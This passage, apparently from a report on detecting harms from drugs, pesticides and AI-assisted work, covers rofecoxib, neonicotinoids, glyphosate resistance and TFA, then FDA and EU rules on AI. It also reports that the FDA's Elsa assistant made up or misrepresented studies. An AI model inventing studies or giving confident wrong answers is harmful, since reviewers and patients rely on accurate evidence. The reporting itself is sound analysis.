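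Moslemzadeh and colleagues examined how soon health records could have revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk. They compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not. Three years of data were enough to show a higher risk among current users. In a second analysis, they compared patients' rofecoxib use just before the event with their use some months earlier, and found a signal after two years.

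The three-year result is the more convincing of the two. In the second analysis, the estimated risk was 3.9 times normal after two years but 1.8 times over the whole period. Rofecoxib was new and its use was growing, so patients were more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, whether or not it harmed them. This could have inflated the early estimate. The researchers also knew which drug and harm to look for. The FDA began paying for a similar study of Californian health records in August 2001, and its project officer first showed his supervisors a draft of the findings three years later.

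More than 80 million people took rofecoxib, which had passed every required test. Moslemzadeh and colleagues say that it may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events, but they apply the colon trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to every user. Patients in that trial were due to take the drug daily for three years, and many people take a painkiller for only a few weeks. The true number is probably much lower, though still very large.

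### Neonicotinoids and bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that attack an insect's nervous system. Farmers mostly use them as a seed coating, and the growing plant carries the chemical into its leaves, nectar and pollen. Bayer introduced the first, imidacloprid, in the early 1990s. French beekeepers soon reported that bees were disappearing near treated sunflowers, and France suspended imidacloprid's use on sunflowers in 1999.

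Regulators had tested neonicotinoid insecticides on bees, mainly by measuring the dose that kills a honeybee within a few days. A bee that feeds on treated flowers usually gets much less than that. In 2012 Henry and colleagues showed that a small dose of one neonicotinoid made honeybees more likely to get lost on the way back to the hive. In the same year, Whitehorn and colleagues reported that bumblebee colonies exposed to another, imidacloprid, produced 85% fewer queens. A test of short-term survival can't detect either effect.

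Rundlöf and colleagues then ran a field experiment in Sweden, published in 2015, that compared eight treated fields of oilseed rape with eight untreated ones. The treated fields had fewer wild bees, and bumblebee colonies beside them grew less. Honeybee colonies showed no clear effect. A honeybee colony has tens of thousands of workers and can replace its losses, but when a solitary bee gets lost, no other bee feeds its young. Regulators had been using the honeybee, one of the hardier bees, as a proxy for all bees.

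The delay therefore occurred mainly because nobody had measured the relevant outcome, and partly because small trial plots expose few bees. Researchers still disagree about how much neonicotinoids have contributed to the wider decline of bees, since parasites, disease and the loss of wild flowers also harm them. The European Union decided that the risk was too high and banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoids in 2018. The United States still allows them, with restrictions.

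### Glyphosate and the weeds that survived it

Monsanto began selling the herbicide glyphosate in 1974, and for two decades no one reported a weed that had evolved resistance to it in the field. Glyphosate killed most growing crops, so farmers used it mainly before sowing and controlled weeds by other methods later in the season. In 1996 Monsanto introduced soybeans that survive glyphosate. Many American farmers then began to spray it over the whole field several times a year and stopped using other herbicides.

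In the same year, researchers in Australia identified a glyphosate-resistant ryegrass. Resistant horseweed appeared in Delaware in 2000, and resistant Palmer amaranth, a much more damaging weed, in Georgia by 2005. Monsanto scientists had argued in 1997 that resistance was unlikely to become common, because making a crop resistant had taken them so much genetic work. Palmer amaranth became resistant through a simpler change. It carries many extra copies of the gene for the enzyme that glyphosate blocks, so it makes more enzyme than the herbicide can disable.

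Resistance is easy to overlook until it is almost too late. Suppose that 1 weed in 10 million is resistant and that spraying kills 95% of the others each year. The ratio of resistant to ordinary weeds then grows 20-fold a year:

| Years of spraying | Share of weeds that are resistant |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 6 | 86% |

In practice, old seeds in the soil slow the spread of resistance, but the pattern is the same. A three-year field trial would end while the herbicide still seemed to work perfectly. The problem took so long to appear because it depended on spraying a large area for many years. The twenty years without reported resistance also misled people, because farmers then used glyphosate more sparingly and alongside other methods.

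After weeds became resistant to glyphosate, farmers went back to older herbicides and ploughing, and companies sold crops that also tolerate other chemicals. No regulator withdrew glyphosate because of the resistance. A separate dispute over whether glyphosate causes cancer reached the US Supreme Court in *Monsanto v. Durnell*.

### Trifluoroacetic acid and two opposite decisions

Diflufenican is a herbicide that European farmers have used since the 1980s. One part of its molecule, a carbon atom with three fluorine atoms attached, can end up as trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) when the rest breaks down. TFA dissolves easily in water and hardly breaks down. LaMotte, in *EPA green-lights more PFAS pesticides despite scientific concerns over toxicity*, puts its half-life at hundreds of years. Some refrigerant gases also turn into TFA, which then falls with the rain.

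Diflufenican is a herbicide that can break down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Safety studies concentrated on the herbicide itself, and laboratories did not routinely test water for a molecule as small as TFA. Danish authorities found TFA widely in groundwater when they screened for it around 2020, and Denmark banned diflufenican in 2025 for contributing to groundwater contamination. In June 2026 the EPA approved diflufenican for maize and soybeans, along with epyrifenacil, another new herbicide that can break down into TFA. IBTimes UK's *Trump Approves Toxic Cancer-Linked Forever Chemical Pesticides On Major Food Crops* contrasts the Danish and American decisions on diflufenican.

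A rough calculation shows why Denmark was worried. If a farmer sprays 100 grams of diflufenican per hectare and all of it eventually turns into TFA, each hectare produces about 29 grams of TFA. Dissolved in 200 millimetres of drainage a year, that is 14 micrograms per litre. The EU limit for a pesticide or a relevant breakdown product in groundwater is 0.1 micrograms per litre, so even a 1% conversion would exceed it. Maize and soybeans cover more than 70 million hectares in the United States. If farmers sprayed a tenth of that area each year at the same rate, the herbicide could add up to 200 tonnes of TFA a year.

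It is much less clear whether those amounts hurt anyone. Also in June 2026, a committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction, and LaMotte quotes its warning that TFA may "damage the unborn child". An EPA spokesperson replied that this was an opinion about hazard, meaning what the substance can do at some dose, and that the EPA had considered breakdown products at "levels people may be actually exposed to". Denmark's and the EPA's positions are both coherent, because Denmark acted on how much TFA reaches the water and the EPA acted on whether the expected amount is harmful.

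The two countries also disagree about whether such pesticides count as PFAS, the persistent fluorinated substances often called "forever chemicals". The EPA's definition excludes molecules with a single fully fluorinated carbon. Many researchers, the European Union and nearly half of US states endorse a broader definition that includes them. The choice of definition matters legally, but it does not change how persistent TFA is.

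The stronger argument for caution is that Denmark's mistake, if it is one, would be easier to reverse than the EPA's. If Denmark is wrong, its farmers can start using a useful herbicide again, though until then they will depend on fewer modes of action and may face more resistant weeds. If the EPA is wrong, the TFA will stay in the groundwater long after spraying stops. The agency seems to accept that the question is open. LaMotte reports that one day after the approvals, the EPA proposed requiring American water suppliers to test for TFA.

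### Why the benefits were visible first

In all four cases the benefit was clear before the product went on sale. Farmers can see within weeks whether a herbicide has killed the weeds. In its early rofecoxib trials, Merck used endoscopy, a camera passed into the stomach, to count ulcers, and it designed VIGOR to measure serious stomach damage. Heart attacks showed up in VIGOR only because the trial was large and also recorded general safety.

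Developers make a trial large enough to detect a drug's benefit, but detecting harms usually takes far more people. Suppose a painkiller raises the share of patients with good relief from 35% to 50%. A trial with about 170 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting that. If the drug also raises the share who have a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the harm, and its designers would have to think of measuring heart attacks.

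Researchers may run a smaller trial in good faith, because one 46 times as large would delay a useful drug and might never find a sponsor. But with smaller trials, the evidence available at launch is nearly always biased in the product's favour.

### Will AI-designed products follow the same pattern?

Faster drug discovery could lead to more harms being found only after approval. If more candidates compete for the same reviewers, regulators may know less about each drug when they approve it. Downing and colleagues found nearly twice as many safety events per drug among those the FDA approved just before its deadline as among other drugs. AI should not reduce regulators' knowledge directly, since it has so far saved time mainly before the first human trial.

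Fast review on its own looks harmless. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many later safety events as other drugs, perhaps because the agency decides quickly when the data are good. Drugs given accelerated approval, which relies on thinner evidence, had 2.2 times as many events as drugs approved without it. If AI companies rely on surrogate endpoints and single trials to bring products out sooner, that is more worrying than the speed of their software.

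Novel chemistry is a better reason for concern, because doctors have less experience with it and toxicity models have less data. For example, The National's *UAE scientists harness AI to discover potential blood cancer drug* (2026) describes Insilico compounds called PROTACs, which make the cell destroy a protein instead of only blocking it, as a conventional drug would. New kinds of drugs have also caused harm without AI. Rofecoxib was the second drug in a new class, and its heart risk turned out to be partly a property of the class.

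Products from one pipeline may also share an undetected harm. Suppose a company sells 20 drugs and each has a 5% chance of a hidden serious harm. If the harms are independent, the company can expect one harmful drug, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 400. If the same toxicity model screened all 20 and had a 5% chance of missing a harm they share, the expected number is still one, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 are harmful. No one has documented such a case. If one occurred, regulators who found the harm in one drug would at least know where to look in the other 19, provided that the company had disclosed which model it used.

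A pipeline can screen for a harm once someone has identified it. TFA is the easiest example because chemists can tell from a molecule's structure whether it might form TFA, and a developer could instruct a model to avoid that structure. The sublethal effects of neonicotinoids would be harder to screen for because there are few measurements on wild bees to train a model on. Prediction helps least with harms that nobody has thought of yet, which cause the longest delays.

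Surveillance has improved as well. Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over drugs on the market in 2007. Among drugs with a safety action in their first five years, the median delay before that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 after the change, according to Doernberg and colleagues, though they found no significant change in the time to first action across all drugs. The FDA also collects reports from doctors, patients and companies, and *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* analyses over 32 million of them. But such reports work poorly when a drug causes a common disease. A doctor who sees a 74-year-old with a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported.

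Harms from rare-disease drugs are hard to detect. In Doernberg and colleagues' analysis of recent approvals, the time to a first safety action was about eight times as long for these drugs as for others, probably because so few people take them. Rentosertib, which treats a rare lung disease, would be in this group. Harms from pesticides are even harder to detect, because no health service keeps records on wild bees, and a country finds a chemical in its groundwater only if it tests for it.

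AI-designed drugs and pesticides must pass the same legal tests as any others, which is a good reason not to assume that they will be more dangerous. But rofecoxib, the neonicotinoids and diflufenican passed those tests too. A sensible starting estimate is therefore that an AI-designed drug has the same chance as any other drug, roughly a quarter to a third, of facing a significant safety action in its first decade or so. This estimate does not apply to farm advice, which faces no such tests and has no comparable record of harms on which to base one.

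If 23% of drugs have such an action and AI makes no difference to safety, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the first ten AI-designed drugs will have one. The first boxed warning will therefore be very weak evidence against the technology. To find out whether AI had doubled the rate, researchers would need to follow about 30 approved drugs for around 12 years each.

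## What happened when AI output was used without independent checks

AI-designed drugs have no track record on the market yet, but people in medicine have already relied on other AI output that nobody had properly checked. A small drug manufacturer let AI agents write its production documents, hundreds of hospitals started using a model that predicts sepsis, and the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant that some employees said invented studies. These cases show how errors get past the people who use AI output and what it takes to find them, although none involves a product that AI discovered.

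### Purolea's AI-written production documents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA investigators inspected the plant in October 2025, and the agency reported their findings in a warning letter dated 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The trade magazine Manufacturing Chemist describes the letter as apparently the first enforcement action to cite misuse of AI as a breach of drug manufacturing rules.

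Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA requirements. The agents wrote drug specifications (the limits a product must meet for properties such as strength and purity), procedures, and master production records (the instructions for making each batch). The regulation 21 CFR 211.22(c) requires a manufacturer's quality unit to approve or reject such documents. The FDA cited Purolea for violating it because the company had not reviewed the AI-written documents for accuracy and compliance.

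The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation, which 21 CFR 211.100 requires. Process validation shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specifications. When the investigators pointed out the missing validation, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

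This omission is the only specific AI error in the letter, and the evidence for it is Purolea's own account. A company in trouble has a reason to blame its software, and the letter does not include what Purolea asked the agent. The FDA objects that nobody checked the AI-written documents, but it does not identify a mistake in any of them.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it starts again and uses AI, the FDA requires an authorised person in the quality unit to review and clear everything the AI produces. That review should catch a wrong number in a specification, but it is less likely to catch an omission, because a reviewer has to know the rules to notice that something is missing. A reviewer unaware of process validation could have approved the same incomplete documents. The FDA also told Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation,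 which is a better remedy for this kind of error.

Some of Purolea's products were still on sale and had not expired. The FDA asked the company to list the drugs it had discontinued, explain how it would verify the quality of those already sold, and act quickly on any complaints or bad test results, for instance with a recall. The company had 15 working days to respond.

Most of the letter concerns failures with no clear connection to AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the plant, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released finished products without testing them for microbes. It relied on suppliers' certificates for its ingredients, including some at high risk of containing a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings. It also sold treatments for shingles and genital herpes that the FDA had never approved. A company run this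 way might well have skipped process validation even without AI. But the FDA does not state whether the AI-written procedures also left out the microbe tests, so AI may have contributed to more of the failures than the letter shows.

In *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, an attorney told Eglovitch (2026) that the letter does not mean the agency is against AI. The letter supports this, since it allows Purolea to use AI again with proper review. The case does not show how well AI discovers drugs, but a company that makes an AI-designed drug will need the same kinds of production documents.

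### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors can struggle to recognise sepsis in time. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The first version used a form of logistic regression, so not everyone would call it AI.

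Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system and found an area under the curve of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

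Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the patients' 38,455 hospital stays. The model issued alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Alerting staff to a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18% of the cases. The model caught 33%, which was better than chance but not by much. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient whose treatment the model could have improved.

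In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two results. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records, which vary between hospitals, and had dated each case from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy could have come from detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, because an alert at that point is of little use.

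Epic had in effect used doctors' recognition of sepsis as a proxy for sepsis itself. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company disputed the study. Singh agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But a hospital that buys an early-warning model needs to know how well it works before doctors have noticed anything.

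Results elsewhere varied widely. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic had reported, in outside tests.

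### Why hospitals adopted it without an outside test

Epic included the model in its records software, so hospitals using the software could turn the model on without buying a separate product. At the time of the Michigan study, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software. Hospitals also had a reason to want the model, because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates and medical guidelines recommend screening.

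Epic developed its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. A large sample does not correct a poor definition of the outcome, though it may have made the evidence look sufficient. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021), in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, criticised Epic for not publishing a validation study.

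Hospitals did not have to wait for such a study before using the model. Each had the records to run its own test, but testing takes skilled staff, and a hospital could easily assume that one of the hundreds of others had already done it. Singh called for more regulatory oversight of clinical software and for open-source models that outsiders can test.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found that the new one performed better at every site.

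| Version | Who tested it | Area under the curve | Share of alerts that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Epic | 0.76–0.83 | Not given |
| First | Michigan researchers, 2021 | 0.63 | 12% |
| First | Researchers at four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Second | Epic | 0.83–0.86 | Not given |
| Second | Researchers at four health systems, 2026 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

This time the outside study's result matched the developer's. Andrew Wong and Singh worked on both outside studies, so their favourable findings on the second version make it less likely that the first result came from hostility to Epic.

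The model still needs checking at each hospital. The Michigan hospital had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed a threshold of 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%.

The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues left them out because the model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches about 42% of the total.

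More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released the replacement. Some may have tested it on their own patients and found it worked well enough. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. But the 2026 study found that the second version performed better at every kind of hospital it covered, so it is hard to see a clinical reason for keeping the first.

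It is unclear how much harm the first version did, because the 2021 and 2026 studies measured accuracy, not deaths. Missed cases hurt patients only if staff relied on the model and became less watchful, or if false alarms distracted them from someone who was really ill, both of which are plausible.

### Elsa, the reviewer's own assistant

The FDA launched Elsa, an assistant built on a language model, in June 2025. The agency is the main outside check on drugs in the United States, so a mistake in its tools could affect the review of a product even if the developer had done everything properly.

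Staff were divided over Elsa from the start, with some telling Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, that it was accurate and helpful, and others that it could give wrong answers. Later that month Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate", or make things up. He then told RAPS (2025), a society for people who work in drug regulation, that this was true only if staff pointed Elsa at a document library and it had to cite its sources. Otherwise, he said, it could invent things like any other language model.

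Compulsory citations give the reader a real document to open, but Elsa's description of that document can still be wrong.

In July 2025, CNN published accounts from six current and former FDA officials about Elsa, the agency's AI tool (Mad in America's *FDA’s Artificial Intelligence is Supposed to Revolutionize Drug Approvals* reproduces the story's opening). The officials found Elsa useful for meeting notes, summaries and email templates. But three current employees and documents seen by CNN indicated that it had also made up studies or misrepresented real ones. Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that employees tested Elsa with basic questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class the agency had approved for children, and got confident wrong answers. Futurism reports that another employee complained of losing time because they had to be extra vigilant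 when using it.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff used Elsa voluntarily, as Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports. He accepted that it could "potentially hallucinate". An FDA spokesman accused CNN of relying on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. That accusation is hard to reconcile with CNN's use of three current employees and documents as sources. The spokesman did not answer when Gizmodo asked whether anything in the story was inaccurate.

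Still, three anonymous accounts cannot establish how often Elsa was wrong, and none connects an invented study to a decision on a drug. Staff said that Elsa lacked access to the documents needed to help with approvals, so there were fewer ways for it to cause harm in 2025. Makary told CNN that most staff used it for "organization abilities" such as finding studies and summarising meetings, according to NOTUS's *They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software*. Invented studies matter when staff use Elsa to find research, although a reader who looks one up will quickly discover the error.

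### What the FDA uses Elsa for now

In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can draft documents, analyse data and search the web through a controlled connection. The agency also merged more than 40 sources of applications and other data into one platform, which it began connecting to Elsa. Access to this data should reduce errors caused by missing information, but it also makes it easier for staff to use Elsa in drug reviews.

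Nextgov's *FDA launches updated AI and consolidated data platform* (2026) reports that the share of FDA employees using generative AI rose from 1% in early 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In April, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Congress that more than 90% of the agency's reviewers were using AI, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. Neither figure shows what staff use AI for or how accurate it is. The 2025 complaints were about an earlier version of Elsa, so they are weak evidence of its current error rate.

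The FDA says that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and outputs. That is a demanding promise, because about 6,000 employees were using Elsa each week in June 2025. If each of them relied on ten of its factual statements a week and 1% of the statements were wrong, there would be 600 errors a week, and 30 would get through even if staff caught 95% of them. Omissions would be harder to catch. If Elsa summarised a 20-page report and left out a warning sign, the only sure way to find out would be to read the report, which would use up the time the summary saved.

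If a company drafts its application with one language model and the reviewer reads it with another, the two models may share blind spots and miss the same errors. Companies could also learn which wording gets a favourable summary from the reviewer's model. The same risks would apply to pesticide reviews, where the EPA plans to use AI.

Responsibility for Elsa also became unclear for a time. Makary and Walsh both left the FDA in 2026, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites a specialist who said it was no longer clear who governed the agency's work on AI. In September the FDA appointed Jared Seehafer to the new post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*.

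### Why some errors lasted longer than others

| Case | Who relied on the output | What the check found | How long the problem lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purolea | The manufacturer and its customers | FDA inspectors found unreviewed documents and no process validation | Until the inspection in October 2025; start unknown |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Staff at hundreds of hospitals | Michigan researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases | Three years from release to the published test; still in use at over 100 organisations in 2025 |
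| Elsa | FDA staff | Employees told journalists about invented and misdescribed studies | Public within two months of launch; present error rate unknown |

The errors that a single user could check were found first. An FDA employee can search for a cited study and find within minutes that it does not exist. Purolea's omission took longer to find because nobody at the company seems to have known the rule. An inspector who knew it found the omission in a three-day visit.

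No single doctor could have found the problem with Epic's model, because few patients have sepsis and even a good model therefore gives many false alarms. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the second version had an area under the curve of 0.92, and 80% of its alerts were still wrong. To tell a good model from a poor one, researchers had to compare thousands of scores with what later happened to the patients. Most predictions from a discovery pipeline are also hard to judge individually, since one failed molecule or one poor harvest is weak evidence that the model is poor.

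Finding an error did not always lead to its correction. The FDA had the legal power to act against Purolea, and the company stopped production. The Michigan researchers could only publish their results and leave each hospital to decide how to respond. Any correction to Elsa would have to come from the FDA, which built and promoted the tool.

### How often unchecked use goes wrong

These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many organisations use AI output without checking it. Three failures would be a rate of 10% among 30 such organisations, but 0.01% among 30,000.

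The cases are also unlikely to be typical. Purolea's use of AI became public because the company told inspectors about it, and homeopathic drugs had been under FDA scrutiny for more than a decade, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). A manufacturer whose unreviewed documents were correct would probably never have received an FDA warning letter, and leaving out such manufacturers makes unchecked AI look more dangerous than it is. But the cases also leave out errors that nobody has noticed, which makes it look safer, and there is no way to tell from the cases which effect is larger.

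The evidence from hospitals is slightly better. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients. Results for the first version of Epic's model vary widely, which suggests that it was useful at some of those hospitals and nearly worthless at others. Estimating how often each happens would require testing the model at a random sample of hospitals, including those where nobody suspects a problem, and recording patient outcomes as well as the accuracy of the scores.

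## What the law requires before and after release

In the United States and the European Union, regulators must approve a new drug or pesticide before a company can sell it, however the company found it. Hospitals, by contrast, could switch on Epic's sepsis model without testing it. For drugs and pesticides, regulators judge the tests of the finished product and mostly don't examine the AI that chose it. For farm advice and a few other kinds of output, no regulator checks the product or the AI.

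### The FDA's draft guidance on AI models

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, describes seven steps for showing that a model is credible in a particular context of use.

In the first three steps, the company works out how much evidence it needs. It states the question the model will help answer, then the context of use, including any other evidence it will consider alongside the model's output. Finally, it assesses the model risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be.

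The FDA gives two hypothetical examples of model risk. In one, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The choice would depend on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone, so the model risk is high. In the other, a manufacturer uses a model to check images of vials for the right amount of an injectable drug. Errors could still harm patients, but the manufacturer also directly measures a sample from every batch, so the decision relies less on the model and the risk is medium.

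Testing a high-risk model can require more data than a company has. Suppose a model is meant to identify a dangerous reaction that 2% of participants have. By the rule of three, the model would have to identify every case in a sample of about 60 before the company could be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 5% of such cases. Finding 60 cases would take about 3,000 participants, as many as in a large Phase 3 trial.

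In the fourth step, the company writes a plan for testing the model. The plan describes the model's design, its training data and how the company will measure performance, with more detail for riskier models. The test data should be independent of the data used to build the model, and could come from a different trial or health system. If a person will act on the output, the company should test how well the person and the model perform together.

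The company then carries out the plan (step five), reports the results and any departures from the plan (step six), and decides whether the model is good enough (step seven), though the FDA can disagree. If the evidence falls short, the company can gather other evidence so that the decision relies less on the model. It can also test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model or give up that use of it. The FDA also wants companies to keep monitoring models that stay in use, for example in manufacturing, because their accuracy can change when the incoming data change.

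None of this is binding, and the guidance would remain only recommendations even in final form. In July 2026 the health department's guidance index still listed the FDA document as a draft. That month Bilodeau reported worries that the departures of senior officials would delay clear guidance on AI, although the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. Binding rules still apply in the meantime, and the FDA used ordinary manufacturing regulations when it acted against Purolea over its AI-written documents.

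### Why discovery is left out

The FDA guidance does not cover AI in drug discovery. The agency does not explain why, but a likely reason is that reviewers can judge the animal and human data on a molecule without knowing how the company found it. The agency's March 2026 draft guidance on alternatives to animal tests also leaves out discovery (Federal Register, 2026).

Whether the guidance applies depends on how a company uses a model. It doesn't cover a toxicity model when the model helps chemists choose a molecule, but it does apply if the company later cites the same model's prediction to justify skipping an animal study. Reviewers would then need to know that the model had also helped to select the molecule, because the winner's curse makes its prediction for that molecule less trustworthy.

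### Ten principles shared with Europe

In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed on ten principles for AI, set out in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Several match the FDA's draft guidance. Developers should define the context of use, match their testing to the risk, test the whole system together with the people who use it, and monitor it over time. They should also respect ethical values, follow existing legal and technical standards, involve experts in both AI and the medical question, and keep traceable records of their data and decisions. Finally, they should use sound engineering and suitable data, and explain in plain language what the model does and where it fails.

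The ten principles create no legal duties. The agencies present them as a foundation for later standards and guidelines, and a company that ignores one breaks the law only if a binding rule requires the same thing. None of the principles requires a check by outsiders, so a company could follow them all without anyone else testing its model.

Under Executive Order 14434, US federal agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". FDA (2026) says that both terms may appear on its website during the transition, and the EPA website lists an "SI Inventory". AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but in these documents the term also covers ordinary prediction models.

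### Computer models as evidence of safety

Some FDA regulations have long referred to "animal" studies when describing the safety evidence a company needs before a first human trial. Congress recognised other methods in 2022, and in September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces "animal" with "nonclinical" in many places. According to the National Law Review (2026), the new definition covers animal studies, tests on cells, organ chips (small devices containing living cells that imitate an organ), chemical tests and computer modelling.

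The FDA used a direct final rule, a shortcut for changes that an agency expects no one to seriously oppose. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless the FDA receives significant objections. If it does, it says it will withdraw the rule and start the normal process with a companion proposal. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), would require the agency to issue a rule putting the 2022 changes into effect.

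The practical change is modest. FDA (2026) says that the rule neither prohibits animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence. A company still has to persuade reviewers that its model suits the question. Under the March draft guidance, reviewers consider four things:

- the decision that the method will support
- whether it reflects the relevant human biology
- whether it gives reliable and repeatable results
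- whether it performs well enough for that decision

The FDA does not require formal validation before it will consider a method. This makes sense when the method's prediction is one piece of evidence among several, but an unvalidated prediction would be a weak basis for replacing a test. The agency accepts that animal studies may remain important for harms that involve several organs. It also published 25 examples of alternative methods from past reviews, but warned that these examples are not a general approval of the methods.

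Diamantas said that the new methods could "complement, or where appropriate, replace" animal studies. Replacing animal studies affects safety differently from complementing them. Suppose that a toxicity model misses 20% of harmful molecules and an animal study misses 30%. If their errors are independent, only 6% of harmful molecules would get past both. A company that designed its molecule with the model has already used that check, so dropping the animal study would raise the missed share from 6% to 20%, even though the model is more accurate than the animal study.

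### Who tests a pesticide

In the United States a company must register a pesticide under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) before selling it. The company submits the formula, test data and information on adverse effects, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026) explains. The EPA then decides whether the product poses an unreasonable risk, taking its costs and benefits into account, and whether the label carries all necessary warnings. The EPA does not review claims about how well the product works, according to Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026). Farmers who buy an AI-designed herbicide therefore depend on the company's field results, or on tests by universities and other farmers.

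In the European Union, one member state assesses a pesticide's active substance, experts from the European Food Safety Authority and other countries review the assessment, and the EU approves or rejects the substance. National authorities then decide on each product that contains it. With narrow exceptions, EU law excludes substances with certain hazards, such as those it classes as known or presumed causes of cancer or reproductive damage. American regulators can accept such a hazard if they expect low exposure and large benefits.

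Under both systems, the applicant carries out or pays for most of the studies, so it has an incentive to leave out bad results. Since 2021, anyone commissioning a safety study for an EU application has had to notify the food safety authority, so regulators can ask about any study the applicant never submits. This rule does not cover the discovery work that led to the molecule.

After registration, American manufacturers must tell the EPA about new evidence of harm, and the agency re-examines each pesticide periodically. Its current review of glyphosate draws on research by people who don't sell the herbicide. In August 2026 it published the results of a literature search for public comment (EPA, *Agriculture News and Alerts*, 2026). A month later it announced an agreement with the health department to widen the evidence (EPA, 2026). Glyphosate has been in use for half a century, but a newly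 designed herbicide will have almost no outside research to review.

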